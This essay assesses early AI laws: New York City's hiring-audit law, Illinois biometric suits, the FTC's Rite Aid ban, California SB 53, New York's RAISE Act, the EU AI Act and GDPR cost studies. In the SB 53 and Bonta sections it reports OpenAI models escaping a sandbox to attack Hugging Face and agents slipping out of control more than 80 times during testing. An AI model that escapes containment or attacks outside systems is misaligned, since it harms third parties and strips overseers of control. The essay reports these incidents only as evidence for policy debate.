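A law on AI, like a company's promise, should count as working only if companies comply with it, someone acts against those that don't, and the harm it targets falls. The first AI laws have a mixed record, and for most of them nobody has measured whether the harm fell.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

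The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The tests cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the audit can also leave out data from a particular period, as long as the published summary discloses this.

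In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit. Some may not have used AI in hiring, and others may have decided that the law did not cover them. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

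Suppose an employer bases its hiring decisions 40% on a tool's score, 30% on the candidate's CV and 30% on the interview. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the CV and 30% for the interview, the law no longer applies, although nearly the same people will get the jobs. Many employers never write such weights down, and outsiders can't check them.

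An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also have a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, because publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim.

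In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but it received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, operators failed to direct three-quarters of the calls to the right place. Few people would have complained even if the helpline had worked well, because candidates rarely know that software has rejected them.

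The fines were large enough to matter. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. If an audit cost $20,000, a hypothetical figure, an employer that cared only about money would buy one if it thought its chance of paying that fine was above 3.7%. The department found one breach where auditors found 17, so employers may not have believed the chance was even that high. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

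Nobody seems to have measured whether hiring in New York became fairer. The law led some employers to publish bias figures for the first time, but too few did so for the figures to show much about hiring across the city.

### Damages and bans

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or the measurements of their face. People can enforce the law themselves instead of relying on a city department. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000, or for $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose, without having to prove any further injury.

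Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users whose faces it had analysed to suggest names for the people in photographs. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, the company shut the feature down and deleted face data for more than a billion people worldwide. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the Illinois case was probably only one of its reasons. But few of the voluntary fixes to AI products went as far.

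The Act had less effect on Clearview, the face-recognition company that supplies many American police departments. The ACLU sued Clearview in 2020, and in the 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to let the state's residents block searches for their faces. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete its database, which has since more than tripled, and police in most other states can still search it.

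A separate group of plaintiffs sued Clearview for collecting their pictures and wanted damages that the company could not afford. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that instead gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time, so they will get more money if its business grows.

Private lawsuits can also punish too harshly. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a company broke the law again every time it scanned the same worker's fingerprint. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, or roughly $1.8 million each. The next year the legislature changed the law to count repeated scans of one person as a single violation, which would limit damages on the same facts to $47.5 million, or $5,000 per worker.

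In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, for five years from using face recognition for security. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones. Employees followed innocent customers around, searched them or called the police. The FTC also ordered Rite Aid to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them.

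Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, when Reuters reported on it, so publicity ended the harm more than three years before the FTC acted. The order made it illegal for the company to start again, which publicity could not do. It also showed other shops what the FTC expected, such as testing a system's accuracy before relying on it. But the wrongly accused customers received no money, and Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, while the ban was still in force.

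The FTC used its general power over unfair business practices, so the case supports Thierer's reliance on existing law, but it also shows how long a victim may wait.

### California's law on frontier developers

The first laws written for frontier developers mostly turn their voluntary promises into duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to the California State Senate. Developers must publish a safety policy and a report on each new frontier model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Every three months, they must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must not lie about these risks or about whether they follow their own policies.

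The table compares SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and with the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Voluntary promise | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Must publish it and follow it | Must publish it and follow it | Must assess and reduce serious risks |
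| Report what a model can do | Must publish a report on each new model | Must publish a report on each new model | Must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it |
| Let outsiders test models | Must disclose whether they did | Must disclose whether they did | The regulator can demand access |
| Warn governments of dangers | Must report critical incidents within 15 days | Must report critical incidents within 72 hours | Must report serious incidents without undue delay |
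| Hold back a dangerous model | Only if the company's own policy requires it | Only if the company's own policy requires it | The regulator can restrict or withdraw a model |

California's SB 53 requires a company to keep its safety promises but lets it choose what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company may also weaken its plan if it publishes the change within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause dangerous work in February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, and the law did not prevent this.

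California's SB 53 failed its first big test when it did not require OpenAI to report that its models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Mission Local reports that a state official told legislators the attack "did not meet the threshold". Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. When a company does have to report an incident, it reports to the state, not to the public.

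Legislators had created part of this gap. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but he is not a neutral judge and nobody can test the claim now.

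It is also hard to tell whether companies obey the duties that do apply. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own policy required, which OpenAI denied. In September the group said OpenAI had released new models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation after the first complaint, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

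### California turns to older law

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)), the same day six technology leaders signed the White House accord. In November he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53, seeking penalties and a court order to stop the dangerous conduct. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits had used the unfair-competition law to sue OpenAI and four other developers (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

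Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control when it did not. If he wins on this point, consumer law will have given a voluntary promise legal force, as defenders of self-correction say it can. A company that promised nothing would be harder to sue on this ground, so developers may respond by promising less.

The investigation has already revealed something that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October OpenAI had published only 19 cases of misbehaviour, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event. Bonta also alleges that his subpoenas did not get him everything he asked for, because OpenAI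 answered them with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Newsom ordered officials to draft new rules, including a version of the shutdown requirement he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November the officials recommended that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and widen incident reporting. They also recommended giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown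 (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), but none of these recommendations is binding yet.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act has no enforcement record yet. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final version as "narrower and less punitive" than the one legislators first passed. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final Act drops the prohibition and caps that fine at $1 million. But it also gives a new state office the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so officials may be able to close a gap like the one in SB 53 without a new statute. Illinois has also passed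 a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU can fine developers much more than California can. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could only encourage companies to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice for that period, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). It could fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, while California could fine the same developer at most $1 million per violation.

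The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer yet, which is unsurprising after four months of enforcement. Its scientific panel of 60 experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The EU has postponed the rules that matter most for bias, which cover "high-risk" systems such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The start date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Even then, a tool that summarised care notes might be exempt, because the Act excludes some systems that only prepare material for a human decision. Employers in New York can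 similarly use the limits of their law's definition to avoid its requirements.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Barmann reports that a broad bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had not passed by mid-November. In October, Politico published a second bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under this bill, the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the broad bill, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

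The White House is also putting pressure on state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If those challenges succeeded and Congress passed nothing, only general law and their own voluntary commitments would constrain frontier developers in the United States.

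### What Europe's data protection law cost

Opponents of AI regulation can cite good evidence that technology laws are expensive. Most of it comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

Janssen et al. (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. The drop in new apps may matter more, since nobody can predict which apps will succeed. If one new app in 1,000 becomes a hit and launches fall from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose 50 hits. Janssen et al. calculated that in the long run GDPR reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third.

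Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that the number of investment deals in young EU technology companies fell by about a quarter relative to the United States after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. This comparison can overstate the damage if investors moved their money from the EU to the United States. If each had 100 deals and ten moved, the EU would have 90 and the United States 110. The EU would then have 18% fewer deals than the United States, although it had lost only 10% of its own and the worldwide total had not changed.

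The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, also helped large companies, at least at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers. Because they tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook, market concentration rose by 17%. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most.

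These studies measured the law's drawbacks but not its privacy benefits. Some of the apps that vanished may have been collecting data without good reason, in which case the law was partly meant to remove them. Still, a broad AI law would probably keep some useful products from ever appearing.

The GDPR figures are a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI laws, because the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data. A compliance cost of $500,000 would be 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $5 million, but 0.005% for a company earning $10 billion. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the start-ups that such a cost would hurt most avoid those duties. The GDPR figures are a much better guide to the burden of the EU's high-risk rules, which will reach many small companies.

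### Faults in particular laws and faults in law itself

Many of the failures above came from choices that legislators or officials could have made differently. New York City could cover every tool that scores candidates, whatever weight an employer gives the score, and could inspect employers without waiting for complaints. California could require developers to report a break-in even if nobody is hurt. Illinois has already corrected its excessive damages, but only 16 years after passing the Act.

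Other faults are harder to remove because they come with any legislation. Laws are slow to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and its first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules in that draft will apply six years and eight months after the proposal, unless the EU delays them again. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 was meant to ease the choice between acting too early and acting too late by making companies produce evidence for later laws. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of evidence legislators needed, but SB 53 played no part in OpenAI's disclosure.

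An agency can revise its rules faster than a legislature can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for not giving an agency that power and argues that a federal law should let agencies set binding standards. But an agency with more freedom is a more valuable target for lobbyists.

Companies will lobby against any law that would cost them money, and in California and New York they got much of what they wanted. This weakens the case for regulation, because self-correction should be compared with the law that survives lobbying rather than the one first proposed. But a company can write its own policy however it likes, without lobbying anyone. Even after it was weakened, California's SB 53 forbids developers to lie about whether they follow their policies.

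Laws also have limited geographic reach. Illinois could not stop Clearview from selling to police in Missouri, and the EU's rules would not have helped the women in Rickman's study, who lived in London. A company can make a voluntary change worldwide, as Facebook did when it deleted face data, but it can also limit the change to places where it faces the most pressure, as Meta did with its fairer system for job adverts.

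Many laws are weakly enforced, and a new agency may do no better than the old ones, but the public can at least find out. The comptroller could inspect the city's files and count the breaches the city had missed, and the city had to respond. No public auditor had the right to check whether OpenAI kept its promise of computing power for safety research.
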